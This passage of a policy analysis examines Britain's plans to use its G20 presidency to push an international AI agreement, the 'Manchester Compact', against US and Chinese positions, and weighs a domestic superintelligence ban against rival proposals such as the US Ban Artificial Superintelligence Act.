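Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, does not expect detailed talks until 2027. The leaders' negotiators usually settle the outline of an agreement at their first meeting, in December or January, and at another in March. Anyone who wants the agreement to include a ban therefore has until about March to get it onto the agenda.

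Enikos.gr reports that some people in government favour two stages. Countries would first agree technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later and probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. Even the first stage may be slow. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, said fully developed standards would take years. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed the kill switch in the Lords, said the four principles needed a lot of work.

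### The United States

President Trump has rejected the idea behind the compact. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". One of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Not everyone in his administration is as relaxed about AI. Miotti quotes Vice President JD Vance telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", though Vance was not proposing a law or an international agreement.

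The Trump administration has also used its G20 presidency to promote lighter regulation. At a meeting in North Carolina in late summer, all the members endorsed its "Carolina Principles", which recommend regulating AI sector by sector and avoiding the creation of new AI regulators. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that leaders would formally adopt them at the December summit. Burnham would then begin his G20 presidency just after the group had adopted principles that discourage strong new controls.

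The two sets of principles could coexist. The Carolina Principles are not binding, and existing regulators could enforce incident reporting. The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, said governments could still write rules for "novel" situations. Superintelligence would surely be novel, and a criminal offence does not require a new regulator. Britain could therefore defend a ban as consistent with the principles, though the Americans would be unlikely to accept that reading. A ban is meant to prevent a harm that has not happened yet, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged governments at the same meeting not to regulate "theoretical and hypothetical harm".

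British ministers have been careful not to offend Washington. Twenty-two countries, including Australia, signed a declaration from Finland and Norway in September on keeping frontier AI under human control. Britain did not sign, although the declaration expressed almost the same principle as Burnham's first guardrail. A person familiar with the government's thinking said it feared that formal agreements at this stage could alienate the White House, according to mitk.am's *Թրամփի պատճառով Բերնհեմի՝ արհեստական բանականության (ԱԲ) ոլորտին առնչվող ծրագրերն արդեն իսկ խաթարվել* (2026), an Armenian report that appears to be translated from Politico. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit.

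This caution has gained Britain some cooperation on defence. In September, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to protect critical infrastructure. But the United States has not come to support international rules, and the White House delayed AISI's access to new models that same month. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in UN work on AI, warned that France, Canada and the European Union might push Britain out of its coordinating role if it stayed too close to Washington.

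### China and the other members

Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He told The Economist that it would be hard to write rules that both the United States and China could accept, according to a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Economist назвал главную тему саммита G20* (2026).

China joined 27 other countries, including the United States, in signing the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and Kratsios said it had signed the Carolina Principles too. The declaration concerned the risks of AI and the principles discouraged new rules, so China's signature on a general text is weak evidence of what it would accept in a binding one. Verification would be much harder for China to accept, because it might require admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres.

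Shortly before the principles were agreed, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for denying China access to its most powerful models. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may ask for access to American technology in return for accepting limits. Britain cannot offer that access. The United States and China can also negotiate directly, and their leaders had planned to discuss AI in Washington.

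Without the United States and China, Britain could form a "coalition of the willing", as a senior figure familiar with the government's discussions suggested to Politico. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian declaration are obvious candidates. Such a group could move faster and adopt stronger rules, perhaps including a ban, because neither Washington nor Beijing could block it. But most frontier development would continue outside its territory, so the group would need a way to influence the countries that stayed out.

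### What the G20 can enforce

The G20 has no founding treaty, court or inspectors, and its leaders decide by consensus. If they adopted the Manchester Compact, it would be a political promise, and a country that broke it would face criticism but no legal penalty.

Political promises can still lead to binding rules. Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to lead the G20, who brought its leaders together in London in 2009 after the financial crisis. The following year, G20 leaders endorsed stricter capital requirements for banks, which became binding only after national authorities put them into their own rules. A G20 agreement on AI would likewise need national laws, so it could delay British legislation but not replace it.

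The financial crisis had also already cost governments a lot of money, and each had banks it wanted to protect. AI incidents have done far less damage so far. Another serious incident before November 2027 might increase support for the compact more than British diplomacy would.

### National law or international agreement first

Ministers' main argument, which they also used against a kill switch, is that a British law would have little effect while most frontier development happens abroad. This is a correct objection to relying on a British ban alone, and campaigners agree. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that only an international prohibition would work.

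The argument is a much weaker reason to delay all domestic legislation. Several companies do frontier research in London, where British law would apply to them. Britain can also set conditions for foreign companies that want British customers. Stuart Harvey, the head of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that the government "should consider making transparency a condition of operating here". Such conditions would work better for incident reporting and safety tests than for a ban, because a company could give up its British customers and continue building superintelligence in California. The government already accepts that some national rules are worth having, since it added its own AI clause to the cyber bill without waiting for the G20.

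Campaigners argue that a domestic ban would make Britain more credible in negotiations. Britain would find it awkward to ask other countries to give up work that it still allowed at home. But it would sacrifice much less than the United States or China, so its example might not persuade them. The example would probably have more influence on countries such as Canada or Australia, which also want protection from systems that others build.

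The LabourList article says that AISI inspired similar bodies in the United States and China, which is some evidence of British influence. However, a testing institute is easy to copy because it costs little and does not restrict companies. Belgium's 2006 ban on cluster munitions is a closer precedent. It came two years before the international convention that Britain waited for, which shows that a national ban can precede a treaty but not that the ban caused the treaty.

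The campaign also argues that a British Act would give negotiators a model text. ControlAI has already published a draft, which could provide most of that benefit. Negotiators could learn more from an Act in force, for example whether inspectors could apply the definition and whether companies found ways round it. The definition would still need work for a treaty, because ControlAI wrote it around threats to the United Kingdom and inspectors would need to be able to apply it in every country.

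The government has the better case in wanting an international agreement before Parliament legislates, but only if it seeks an international ban, which it has not yet done. If every G20 member adopted the four guardrails as announced, building superintelligence could still be legal in all of them. Supporters of a ban therefore disagree with ministers about what an agreement should contain as well as when Parliament should legislate, and waiting for the Manchester summit would settle only the timing.

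### Could another country ban superintelligence first?

The most prominent rival is the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders introduced in the Senate on 23 September and Representative Casar introduced in the House the next day. Both versions went to committee, and neither had become law when The Standard described them in early November. The House version's moratorium would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules.

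Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in January 2027. Their position will be stronger then, because Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November, according to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But they would normally need 60 votes to get a bill through the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, up to 40 of those House votes and 11 of those Senate votes would have to come from outside the party. Wiblin thinks Congress is more likely to pass narrower measures or attach them to bills the government needs. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about six months before the British Parliament must dissolve, so a more sympathetic president could still sign an American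 ban before Britain's next general election.

No country appears to have enacted a superintelligence ban by 4 December 2026. Sobel's bill was apparently the first of its kind, and a law passed since September would have attracted much attention. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but does not ban superintelligence.

A smaller country could act before Britain or the United States. Finland and Norway already want global oversight, and neither has a leading frontier laboratory that might object. A ban in either country would cost little and could pass quickly if the government supported it, but it would stop almost no existing work. A British ban would restrict frontier research by Google DeepMind and several American companies, so it could matter more to other governments even if a smaller country acted first.
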